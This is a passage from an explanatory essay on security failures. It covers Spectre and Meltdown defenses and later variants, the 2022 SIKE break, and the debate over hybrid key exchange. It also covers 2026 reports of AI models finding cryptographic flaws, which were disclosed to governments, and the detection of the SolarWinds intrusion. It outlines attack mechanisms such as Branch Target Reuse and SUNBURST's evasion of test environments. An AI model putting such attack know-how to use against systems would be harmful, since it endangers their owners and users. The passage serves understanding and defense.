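That discussion also shows that knowing where to look helped little until someone believed there was something to find, since some of the best-informed people in the field considered the right idea and set it aside. Fogh had just got a Spectre-style test to work when he visited Graz in March 2017, and he suggested that the processor might leak kernel memory. He and his hosts, Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz, were "super skeptical" and decided to finish other projects first. In July Fogh tried to read kernel memory on his own, failed, and published the failure. By then Horn had already sent in his report.

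### How unforeseen was it?

Intel had described part of the effect in its manual for programmers. Horn quotes a passage on "implicit caching", which warns that data may enter the cache even though it "may never have been accessed in the normal von Neumann sequence", the order in which the program's instructions are supposed to run. Intel listed branch prediction as one cause and said the effect occurs on the P6 and later processor families. By 2005, most of what Spectre requires was in print for a reader who also knew about cache timing.

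The passage only described the processor's behavior, though, and did not warn that secrets could escape. Nobody seems to have pointed out in the 1990s or 2000s that an attacker could choose which data the processor fetched by mistake and then read it back. Spectre was therefore unforeseen, but people were well able to discover it, because it only combined familiar parts in a new way. An attacker who reads everything and patiently tries combinations might find such flaws without any insight that people would struggle to follow.

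### KAISER, a repair for a smaller problem

One team had already written most of the defense against Meltdown, whether by luck or foresight. To exploit a kernel bug, an attacker usually needs to know where certain code or data is in memory. Operating systems therefore move the kernel to a random location each time the computer starts, a measure called KASLR. The leaks that Hund and others found revealed that location. A program could try to read a kernel address and tell from how long the attempt took whether anything was there.

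In *KASLR is Dead* (2017), Gruss, Lipp and colleagues responded with KAISER, a system that gives each process two versions of the tables that translate addresses into places in physical memory. While the program's own code is running, the processor uses a version that contains almost nothing of the kernel. When the program calls the kernel, the processor switches to the full version by changing one bit in the address of the table. The team measured a slowdown of only 0.28 percent.

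KAISER stops Meltdown because the forbidden address no longer maps to any memory, so the processor has nothing to fetch. Lipp and colleagues, some of whom had written KAISER, tested it and found that it stopped the leak. But Intel's design requires a few kilobytes of the kernel to stay mapped, so they concluded that no software patch could close the hole completely. *Fallout* reports a consensus among academics and companies that KAISER protects against Meltdown if programmers implement it correctly.

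This protection was less accidental than Lipp and colleagues' word for it, "inadvertent", suggests. Meltdown and the leaks of the kernel's location that KAISER targeted all depended on the same arrangement, in which every program could refer to the kernel's addresses and only a permission mark stopped it from reading the memory there. KAISER removed that arrangement, whereas repairing each location leak separately would have left Meltdown open.

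It did nothing against Spectre, which doesn't need that arrangement. The KAISER team had also considered Evtyushkin's leak through the branch predictor but ruled it out of scope, partly because the attack required detailed knowledge of the predictor, which nobody had yet worked out for Intel's recent Skylake chips. The second form of Spectre also exploits the branch predictor, and within months Kocher and colleagues had some of their tests working on Skylake.

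Daniel Gruss (2017) posted KAISER to the Linux developers' mailing list on May 4, 2017, under the heading *KAISER - do not map kernel in user mode*. Horn joined the discussion the next day, and four weeks later he sent the chip makers his report. Because the code already existed, the makers of Windows, Linux and OS X could prepare their own versions before Meltdown became public.

### Site Isolation

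Browsers needed a different defense, because a web page can use Spectre to read anything in its own process's memory. Since about 2008, browsers had run web pages in *renderers*, processes with few permissions that turn a page's code into what the user sees. This protected the computer from malicious pages but didn't reliably protect one site from another, because a bank's page and an attacker's page could share a renderer.

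*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google's Chrome team gave each site its own renderer process. The team began the work because attackers could take over a renderer through browser bugs and then steal data from other sites in the same process. When Spectre appeared, the separation turned out to help against it too. A page can still use Spectre to read all the memory in its process, but it gains nothing if that memory holds only its own data.

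Separate processes were not enough. A page can load pictures and scripts from other sites, so an attacker's page could request a bank statement as if it were a picture. The browser would fail to display it, but the statement would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore inspects responses before they reach the page's process and withholds any it can confirm are web pages or data in common formats. It still lets through pictures, videos and scripts from other sites, because blocking them would break too much of the web.

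About 350 contributors worked on Site Isolation over five years, adding or changing some 450,000 lines of code. Among desktop users, it increased Chrome's total memory use by 9 to 13 percent. Overall, pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to show their first content. The delay was small because Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network. Pages reached with the back or forward button appeared up to 28.3 percent later, because there was often no such wait. Chrome's engineers judged the extra memory use and delays acceptable on desktops and laptops, but in 2019 they had not yet brought Site Isolation to phones.

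Browser makers also tried narrower defenses. They further reduced the precision of their clocks, but Reis and colleagues considered this ineffective because programmers can build a precise clock in many ways and can also stretch a small time difference until a coarse clock detects it. Changes to the JavaScript compiler, which translates a page's code into processor instructions, slowed some programs by up to 15 percent and could not keep up with the growing number of variants. With Site Isolation in place, Chrome dropped the compiler changes and restored the precise clocks. As with Rowhammer, defenses that targeted one step of the known attacks did not last as well as one that did not depend on how the attack worked.

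Site Isolation also did its original job of containing bugs that let an attacker bypass the separation between sites. Its designers counted 94 such bugs reported between 2014 and 2018, and the new design makes bugs of this kind harmless, except for a few kinds of data it doesn't protect. Chrome received two reports of such bugs in the six months after the mid-2018 release, compared with nine in the previous six months, though that is a small sample. This benefit did not depend on Spectre, which helps to explain why Google funded the project for years before anyone outside a few laboratories knew of the flaw. A browser maker that started in January 2018 would have needed years to catch up.

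Reis and colleagues nevertheless call Site Isolation necessary but "not sufficient" against "unforeseen attacks". It relies on the operating system to keep processes apart, and the operating system relies on the processor. An attack that crosses from one process to another, or into the kernel, bypasses Site Isolation. Reis and colleagues excluded such attacks from their threat model and left them to other defenses, such as KAISER's successors in the operating system.

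Putting secrets in separate processes was a trusted defence, but it has since failed in some cases. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes reading another process's data on recent Intel processors. The defence depended on a processor command that should erase all the predictions one program could use to mislead another. A mistake in Intel's microcode, the built-in software that controls the processor, allowed some predictions to survive.

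### Variants up to 2026

New forms of Spectre appeared almost at once. By July 2018, *Speculative Buffer Overflows* had shown that code running on a wrong guess could also write past the end of an array. The processor later discards the write, but until then the write can redirect it to different code. Researchers have since kept finding gaps in the repairs, and some found them by studying the repairs.

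Johannes Wikner of ETH Zurich was examining Intel's protection against an earlier variant called Retbleed when he noticed a strange signal from the cache that appeared whether the protection was on or off. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich researchers discover new security vulnerability in Intel processors* reports that his colleague Rüegge traced the signal and found a new attack. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* quotes the team as saying that the attack "brings back the full might" of the second form of Spectre on Intel chips.

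Other repairs failed because they covered only the attack routes that designers knew about. Chip makers had restricted how one program's jumps could influence predictions in the kernel. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) got around this on ARM processors by manipulating how the processor updates its record of past jumps, without feeding it the attacker's own jumps. A demonstration read kernel memory at about 3 kilobytes per second. Later that year, researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, an attack that lets someone renting a virtual machine steal disk encryption keys from the host's software on an AMD Zen 4 processor. It reads only 32 bytes per second, according to the summary in Semiconductor Engineering (2025), and the host can prevent it with little loss of performance by clearing the predictor at the right moments.

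Choosing those moments is hard. In August 2026 researchers at MIT described Interrupt Injection, in which a program times a hardware interrupt to arrive after the processor has cleaned its predictor but before the kernel uses it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this can bypass defenses on both Intel and AMD processors. Intel responded in *TONTOU* (2026), named after the researchers' term for the gap between cleaning and use, that the behavior resembles cases its guidance already covers. It planned no further advice and said it had not seen a real-world attack of this kind succeed on its processors.

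Branch Target Reuse followed a month later. It exploits *just-in-time compilers*, which translate a program into processor instructions as it runs and reuse the memory when the program is no longer needed. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by VUSec, an academic security group in Amsterdam, explains that the attacker first has a program translated and jumps to it repeatedly, so that the processor records where it begins. The attacker then gets that program deleted and a second one put in the same memory, so that the recorded address points into the middle of the second program. When the processor guesses that it should jump there, it reads the bytes from the wrong starting point, and they form different instructions, which the attacker has prepared.

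VUSec used this method to read arbitrary memory from the Linux kernel on modern Intel processors despite all the enabled defenses. It read 8 bytes per second, more than 60,000 times slower than Meltdown's best rate. That is still fast enough for an attacker to find something short by following the kernel's own records and copy it, and VUSec's demonstration retrieved the scrambled form of the administrator's password. The Linux developers responded by clearing the predictor on every processor core when such memory is reused. The chip makers said that the tools for a defense already existed and that software should apply them.

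VUSec's other two targets show how much depends on the separation behind these repairs. GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in many languages, has a strict mode that adjusts every memory address so that it can't point outside the sandbox. Branch Target Reuse can jump past the adjustment, but in tests the compiler's other activity erased the predictions before the attack could use them. For Firefox, VUSec built only a proof of concept, which might leak tens of bytes per second. Firefox had not yet fully separated sites into different processes, so the attack could reach data from other open tabs.

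Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, had also chosen an arrangement that uses fewer computing resources than full separation. Its Workers service relied on Dynamic Process Isolation, which gives a program its own process only when there seems to be a reason to. In 2024 and 2025, Cloudflare reassessed the risk of remote Spectre attacks on the service (Cloudflare, 2026). The resulting paper found that the system as deployed "was insufficient", The Hacker News reported. Cloudflare improved the system and added barriers inside the process. The researchers accessed no customer data, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had attacked the service this way in the past three years.

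### What removing the class would cost

Each repair leaves gaps, but chip makers still let their processors guess because guessing makes them faster. Speculative Buffer Overflows calls running ahead at forks the most important optimization in processors that guess, which include nearly every fast processor sold today. Lipp and colleagues say that turning off out-of-order execution would have a "devastating" effect on speed. Software could order the processor to wait at every fork, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely, and owners would have to recompile their old software.

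Hiding the effects of a processor's guesses would slow it less than giving up guessing, but they are hard to hide completely. A processor could keep speculative fetches out of the cache until it knows that the guess was right, but Kocher and colleagues showed that secrets could still leak. For instance, a discarded multiplication may keep the multiplying circuit busy and delay the next multiplication, and the delay can depend on a secret. They concluded that almost any observable effect of discarded work can leak information. They argued that a lasting solution requires chip makers to specify what a processor may reveal about the programs it runs, and then to build processors that comply.

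Until such processors exist, the risk falls mainly on machines where an attacker can run code alongside someone else's secrets. A computer that runs only its owner's programs can keep its fast processor with little risk from Spectre. Browsers and cloud services constantly run strangers' code, so their makers have to isolate it in separate processes or on separate machines, and keep repairing the boundaries between them.

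## Encryption broken by unexpected mathematics: SIKE in 2022 and the AI findings of 2026

Spectre affects only machines with certain processors, but a fast solution to the mathematical problem behind an encryption scheme would simultaneously expose every system that uses the scheme, even if the hardware and software worked perfectly.

### Problems that people believe to be hard

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret key while somebody listens. A browser and a shop's website do this before the customer types a card number. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 47. Alice secretly picks 9, raises 5 to the ninth power, divides by 47 and sends Bob the remainder, 40. Bob secretly picks 13, does the same and sends 43. Alice then raises 43 to the ninth power and Bob raises 40 to the thirteenth. Both divide the result by 47 and get the remainder 22, which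 is their key.

An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 47, 40 and 43 must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 47. Anyone can do this by trying every power when the numbers are this small, but nobody has published a method that would finish in a useful time on an ordinary computer when they are hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same with points on a curve and needs much shorter numbers. RSA, the other common system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Digital signatures also rely on these problems. Websites use them to prove their identity, and software makers use them to vouch for their updates.

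Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, explains that each has some mathematical structure, which designers hope they understand well enough to rule out a shortcut. Their confidence comes from years of failed attacks. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, the mathematician Jeffrey Hoffstein warns that a new algorithm may still appear one day. Pimpale (September 2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, called the assumptions "shaky" and suggested that AI might break them.

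A break would also expose old messages, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and read it once someone finds a way to decrypt it. *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security agencies considered this practice, "harvest now, decrypt later", a leading concern in September 2026. Switching to a new algorithm protects only new messages, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary already holds. Signatures are less exposed, because a forged signature only fools someone who still accepts the old algorithm.

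### The fall of SIKE

A large quantum computer could quickly solve the factoring problem and the one that protects Alice and Bob. Nobody has built one big enough, but NIST, the US standards institute, began looking for replacements in 2016 because switching algorithms worldwide is slow. In July 2022 it chose four for standardization and moved several other candidates to a fourth round, partly to avoid depending on a single kind of mathematics. SIKE, one of those in the fourth round, had the shortest messages of all the candidates but was slower than many. Its core was SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011.

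SIKE replaces Alice and Bob's numbers with walks through an enormous network. Each point in the network is an elliptic curve, and a line joins two points if a map called an isogeny turns one curve into the other. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Alice takes a secret walk along one kind of line and Bob along another, and both announce where they ended up. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and they arrive at the same curve. The network is so tangled that even a short walk seems to end at a random point, so the endpoints reveal little about the route.

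But to repeat her walk from Bob's curve, Alice needs to know which lines there correspond to the ones she took before. So Bob also tells her where his walk carried two agreed points of the starting curve, and she does the same for him. Researchers had long worried about these extra points. Some had used them to attack variants of SIDH with unusual settings, but their methods did not work on SIKE.

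On July 30, 2022, 25 days after SIKE entered the fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven published an attack that retraces Bob's walk step by step. Bob could have gone three ways at each step, so the attacker guesses one and checks the guess with a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem is about abelian surfaces, two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The attacker glues two curves together into such a surface and uses the extra points to send it through a series of maps. If the guess was right, the resulting surface splits into two curves again.

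A wrong guess almost never passes this test. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that for a system built on a prime *p*, about *p*³/2880 surfaces do not split and only about *p*²/288 do. A random surface therefore splits with probability about 10/*p*, and in the smallest version of SIKE proposed to NIST, *p* has 131 digits. The best general attack known before 2022 took about *p*^(1/4) steps, more than 10^32 for that version. By Sutherland's estimate, the new attack needs a few hundred checks.

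The original code ran on a single processor core. Pope and several collaborators rewrote it within days to run on free software, and Castryck and Decru later reported faster times of their own in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023).

| Version of SIKE | Original code, one core | Pope's version | Castryck and Decru, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 (lowest security) | 62 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
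| SIKEp503 | 2 h 19 min | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 8 h 15 min | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 (highest security) | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 hours | 3 h 15 min |

Longer keys could not protect SIKE from the new attack. The older attack is nearly 10^24 times harder against the largest version of SIKE than against the smallest, but the original code for the new attack took only 20 times longer.

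Dustin Moody, a leader of NIST's project, told Quanta Magazine that the attack "came out of the blue". Jao called the approach very unexpected, because it solved a problem about simple objects by using more complicated ones. Decru had originally wanted to build on SIDH. He and Castryck found the attack within a day or two of reading Kani's paper.

As with Spectre, the ideas behind the attack had all been published, and specialists had already identified SIKE's weak point. But someone could read widely and still miss the connection. Kristin Lauter, who had helped to develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, said "shame on me" for not thinking of it.

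NIST's open competition exposed SIKE to attack before it became a standard. The previous round had done the same for Rainbow, a signature scheme that Ward Beullens broke in a weekend. But SIKE had survived eleven years of study, so it could easily have been in wide use by the time someone read Kani's paper.

### Hybrid key exchange

Some real traffic had already used SIKE in 2019, when Google and Cloudflare tested it on connections between Chrome and Cloudflare's servers. They combined it with X25519, a common elliptic-curve exchange, in a *hybrid*, where the browser and the server carry out both exchanges and mix the resulting secrets into one key. An attacker needs both secrets to compute the key, so anyone who had recorded the test traffic and used the new attack in 2022 would still have had to break X25519.

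A hybrid is defense in depth with layers that share little mathematics. Cryptographers disagree about whether hybrids are worth the extra complexity now that NIST has a standard for post-quantum key exchange, ML-KEM. Its security relies on the apparent difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In February 2026 a working group of the IETF, which writes internet standards, made a last call for objections to using ML-KEM alone for key exchange in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

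The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes his view that it is best to put post-quantum encryption on top of elliptic curves. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), he argues that software flaws are reason enough to use both. Programmers still make exploitable mistakes in elliptic-curve software after decades of practice, and the software for ML-KEM is much newer. In December 2023 Bernstein noticed that some of it leaked information through its timing, a flaw known as KyberSlash. He also distrusts the NSA, which in 2013 was spending $250 million a year on efforts that included influencing commercial standards so that it could exploit them.

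People who prefer a single algorithm point out that a hybrid requires more code to write and check, more combinations to support, and another migration later to remove the old half. The old half is also useless against a quantum computer. daily.dev's *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines* summarizes one engineer's recommendation to drop hybrids for authentication and use only ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard.

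Another argument for trusting ML-KEM by itself is that the NSA would not protect its own secrets with weak cryptography. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, attributes this assumption to Sophie Schmieg, who had published a reply to Bernstein. Williams finds Schmieg's case that ML-KEM has no back door convincing, but notes that Bernstein was worried instead that it might be weak.

The case for hybrids is stronger for key exchange than for signatures. If ML-KEM is broken in ten years, an eavesdropper will be able to read any traffic recorded in the meantime that only ML-KEM protected, whereas people can stop accepting a broken signature algorithm. Adding X25519 as a second exchange also takes only 32 more bytes in each direction, when ML-KEM already sends more than a thousand. SIKE is an example of a post-quantum algorithm that was broken while the older algorithm used alongside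 it remained secure.

### The findings of 2026

Castryck and Decru found their attack themselves, but by 2026 AI systems were finding such attacks too. According to Keyfactor, a security company, Anthropic reported an AI-led attack in July on HAWK, a candidate for standardization that then dropped out of contention. The same day, Anthropic reported an attack on a version of AES-128, a widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Keyfactor notes that this attack is impractical even against the weakened version and does not affect the full cipher.

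On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It said the attack had no practical consequences but made the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to keep to their existing timetables for adopting the new standards (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

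On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies warned in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in wide use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

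The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said the public need not worry about their bank accounts.

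Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had independently come across flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and that the public faced no immediate threat. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

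Neither the companies nor the governments have said which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are than people had thought, or how much computing power an attack would take. It is not public whether the two companies found the same weakness. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack requires a quantum computer. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

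Outsiders have tried to infer the rest from official advice, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of their reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed more specifically that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

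The NSA's guidance somewhat supports this guess. The agency tells operators to remove several methods that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, and suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems anyway. The NSA could have given the same instructions without any new discovery.

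If Valsorda is right, the weakened curves include X25519, the second layer in the 2019 tests. The two layers had independent weaknesses, but in that case someone who recorded the traffic could break SIKE with the 2022 attack, keep the recording, and perhaps break X25519 later.

### Disclosure, and the precedent of DES

The companies' decision to keep their methods secret gives owners time to change their systems, but it also keeps them from learning which systems to change first. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Stopping legitimate researchers would therefore leave defenders without a warning and would not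 stop adversaries. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she saw the findings as a reason to make defenses more adaptable, not as a sign that current encryption was failing.

Two companies separately found weaknesses, which supports Goldwasser's premise. So does the history of Spectre, which several people reported within months of one another. Her conclusion also depends on defenders using the warning before someone else finds or steals the method. A laboratory that finds an attack creates a secret worth stealing, and the companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models. The companies also have a commercial interest in continuing the research, though this doesn't make her argument wrong.

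In an earlier case, people who knew such a secret used it to strengthen a cipher without telling anyone. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in which both parties use the same secret key, and the NSA reviewed the design. DES scrambles data with tables called S-boxes. IBM did not publish all its reasons for choosing these tables, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

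In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits and studies how the results differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal parts of the key. The method was effective against many ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the technique by 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. A reader commenting on the technology news site LWN (2025) credits the NSA with insisting on the change, but in Coppersmith's account IBM's own team did the work.

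DES could therefore resist an attack that public researchers described only about sixteen years later. Other designers did not know about the attack, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, proved badly vulnerable to it. Williams recalls that the NSA also weakened DES by having its key shortened from 64 bits to 56, which made the key 256 times easier to find by trying every possibility. As the LWN commenter remarks, outsiders cannot tell which NSA interventions strengthen a system and which weaken it.

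Owners of computer systems had a similar problem in December 2026, when officials asked them to act on evidence they could not see. They did not have to rely entirely on trust, because NIST had chosen the recommended algorithms in an open competition. Someone who still doubts the advice can use a hybrid, which keeps the old algorithm and adds the new one.

### Why a replacement was ready

*Cryptographic agility* is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly, without redesigning the system. Web connections already have much of it. A browser sends the server a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. Software makers can add a new algorithm in an ordinary update, and connections use it once both ends support it. By December 2026 post-quantum encryption protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic, according to Whitehouse, and most users had not needed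 to do anything.

Other equipment is harder to change. Pope notes that old algorithms such as 3DES and MD5 were still in use in 2022. In its advisory, the NSA tells operators to list their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Adding a new algorithm isn't enough, because an attacker who can interfere with the negotiation may make both sides use an old one they still accept.

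Updates also depend on cryptography, because a device accepts an update only if a digital signature shows that it came from the maker. Many of these signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker who could forge these signatures could install malicious software through the channel meant to deliver the repair. Update signatures are therefore part of the trusted base, and makers have to replace them before an attack becomes practical.

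Agility also requires a replacement to switch to. NIST had one because it had been preparing for quantum computers, and that work took eight years, from the call for proposals in 2016 to the first finished standards in 2024. At that pace, work begun only in December 2026 would have finished in 2034. Ma (2026) observes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that AI found the new flaws, but they probably affect the same older systems that post-quantum cryptography was meant to replace.

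This resembles KAISER, which stopped Meltdown although its designers had built it for a smaller leak. Post-quantum algorithms do not use factoring or the problem behind Alice and Bob's exchange, so a shortcut for either does not affect them, no matter who finds it or what kind of computer it runs on. The NIST project could help against an unforeseen threat because that threat and the expected one attack the same assumption, which the project removed.

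The replacement also rests on a shared assumption, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices. Anthropic's November papers reduced confidence in that mathematics. In July another researcher had announced a result that would have weakened lattice cryptography's resistance to quantum computers, but three other researchers refuted it within about two weeks, according to Keyfactor. NIST has alternatives that do not use lattices: the signature scheme SPHINCS+, built from hash functions, and HQC, a key exchange based on error-correcting codes that it chose as a backup in 2025. SIKE was another possible alternative until it was broken in 2022.

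Even a good replacement can come too late for some secrets. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. If information must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new cryptography takes *y* years, and an attack is *z* years away, some secrets are exposed whenever *x* + *y* > *z*. Medical records that must stay private for 20 years are at risk from an attack 22 years away if the switch takes three.

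Planners used to estimate *z* by following progress on quantum computers, which are large and expensive to build. A mathematical discovery gives much less warning, and since the 2026 findings outsiders cannot tell whether *z* is already close to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI cut *y* for their own systems to months. The NCSC, which also knew about the discovery, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. A faster switch cannot protect messages encrypted with the old algorithms if someone has already recorded them.

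## SolarWinds and NotPetya: detecting and surviving an intruder already inside

In 2020 Russian spies altered a SolarWinds software update before the company signed it. Stronger signatures, which prevent forged updates, would not have stopped them. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian military hackers used another company's updates to wreck computers around the world. Both attacks got in through routine updates that victims installed themselves. The damage then depended on how soon the victims noticed, how far the intruder could move and whether they could rebuild their systems.

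### A poisoned update with a valid signature

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring and managing the devices on a network. Intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. How they got in remains uncertain, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely ways: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

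The intruders slipped a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST, into Orion by tampering with the computers that turn its source code into the finished product. They did not change the stored source code, where a programmer might have noticed. They made a trial run in October 2019. SolarWinds released the infected versions between March and June 2020 with its genuine digital signature, so a customer who checked the signature found nothing wrong.

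Once installed, SUNBURST contacted an internet address that the intruders controlled, using traffic that resembled Orion's own. It waited for irregular periods between contacts and stopped if it seemed to be running in an analyst's test environment, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from CISA, the agency that helps protect US civilian government networks. Administrators commonly gave Orion broad privileges across the network, which also made it a good place for the intruders to start.

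Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, though some never installed it. The FBI counted more than 16,000 affected customers, but found that the intruders had gone further at only nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organizations. The intruders probably left most of the others alone by choice, since spies who want particular information and hope to stay hidden have little reason to enter 16,000 networks. The small number of deeper intrusions therefore doesn't show that the other networks were well defended.

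In answer to a question from Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking the Orion server's outgoing connections would have stopped the malware. CISA had seen networks where such a firewall blocked the malware's attempts to connect and no further exploitation followed. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion had no need to contact unknown servers, so most owners could have used such a firewall rule with little disruption. The rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusal by default to traffic leaving a trusted machine. An administrator could write it without imagining a poisoned update. CISA cautioned that the rule does not help against every kind of intrusion and that some agencies may not be able to use it.

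### How FireEye noticed

The infected updates had been circulating for about eight months when somebody noticed an intruder and traced the intrusion back to them. In late November 2020 the security company FireEye received an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. FireEye's chief executive recalled that such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out (Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). Staff checked anyway and learned that the employee had no new phone.

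More than 100 people then worked on the investigation for weeks. After they had exhausted almost every other lead, they examined a SolarWinds server, took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the malware the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy also activated a feature that made SUNBURST shut itself down, but this did not remove intruders who had already set up other ways in.

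FireEye had better people and records than almost any other victim, but the intruders had still been in its network for several months. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes Mandia explaining that the intruders were active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes a week apart. Other victims didn't know they had been breached until the police or a business partner told them.

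The government's detection system, EINSTEIN, relied mainly on attack signatures, and nobody yet had one for this intrusion. CISA told Wyden that commercial tools that didn't rely on signatures had missed it too. It knew of no organization whose monitoring for unusual network behavior would have caught the intrusion. FireEye's alert was about a change to an account, not a pattern in network traffic, and it was useful only because a person checked whether the change was genuine.

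A widely used attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose 100 organizations each have an independent 3 percent chance of detecting an intruder. The chance that at least one succeeds, and can warn the others, is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. That chance is lower if they all use similar monitoring tools, and an intruder can reduce it further by attacking fewer targets. This may be one reason the Russians left most of the infected networks alone.

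### Familiar steps after an unexpected entry

Most customers trusted Orion's updates and weren't guarding against them, but the NSA had long included attacks through suppliers in its threat model.

The intruders' next steps were even more familiar. They needed accounts with access to the e-mail they wanted. Many organizations have one server that checks users' passwords and issues signed tokens, which e-mail and other services accept as proof of identity. The intruders stole the signing keys and made their own tokens. The security company CrowdStrike told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the intruders exploited what it called systemic weaknesses in Windows authentication to impersonate legitimate users and bypass the second login step.

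Impersonation can leave traces. CISA advised looking for tokens valid for 24 hours instead of the usual one hour, tokens with no matching login, and users who seemed to log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. It also suggested looking for people acting outside their normal duties, such as someone in human resources opening a database on cyber threats. These checks don't depend on how the intruder got in. They also applied to related break-ins CISA investigated at organizations where nobody had exploited Orion, including some that began with guessed passwords.

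A spy can choose among many ways in, but must eventually read the files and send copies out. Monitoring those later steps can therefore catch someone who used an unknown route. It works less well if the intruder behaves just like the person they are impersonating, or if the owner keeps poor records. Some cheaper Microsoft licenses did not log the kind of mailbox access the intruders used. Six agencies told GAO they could not collect enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quote GAO's warning that the intruders may still have had hidden access to some networks more than a year after the breach was discovered.

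SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different login credentials for each, and comparing the results. An intruder repeating the attack would now have to alter all three in the same way. But the three environments share the same source code, so a malicious change there would appear in all of them. The voting computers proposed against Rowhammer are likewise vulnerable to a flaw in anything they share.

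### NotPetya at Maersk

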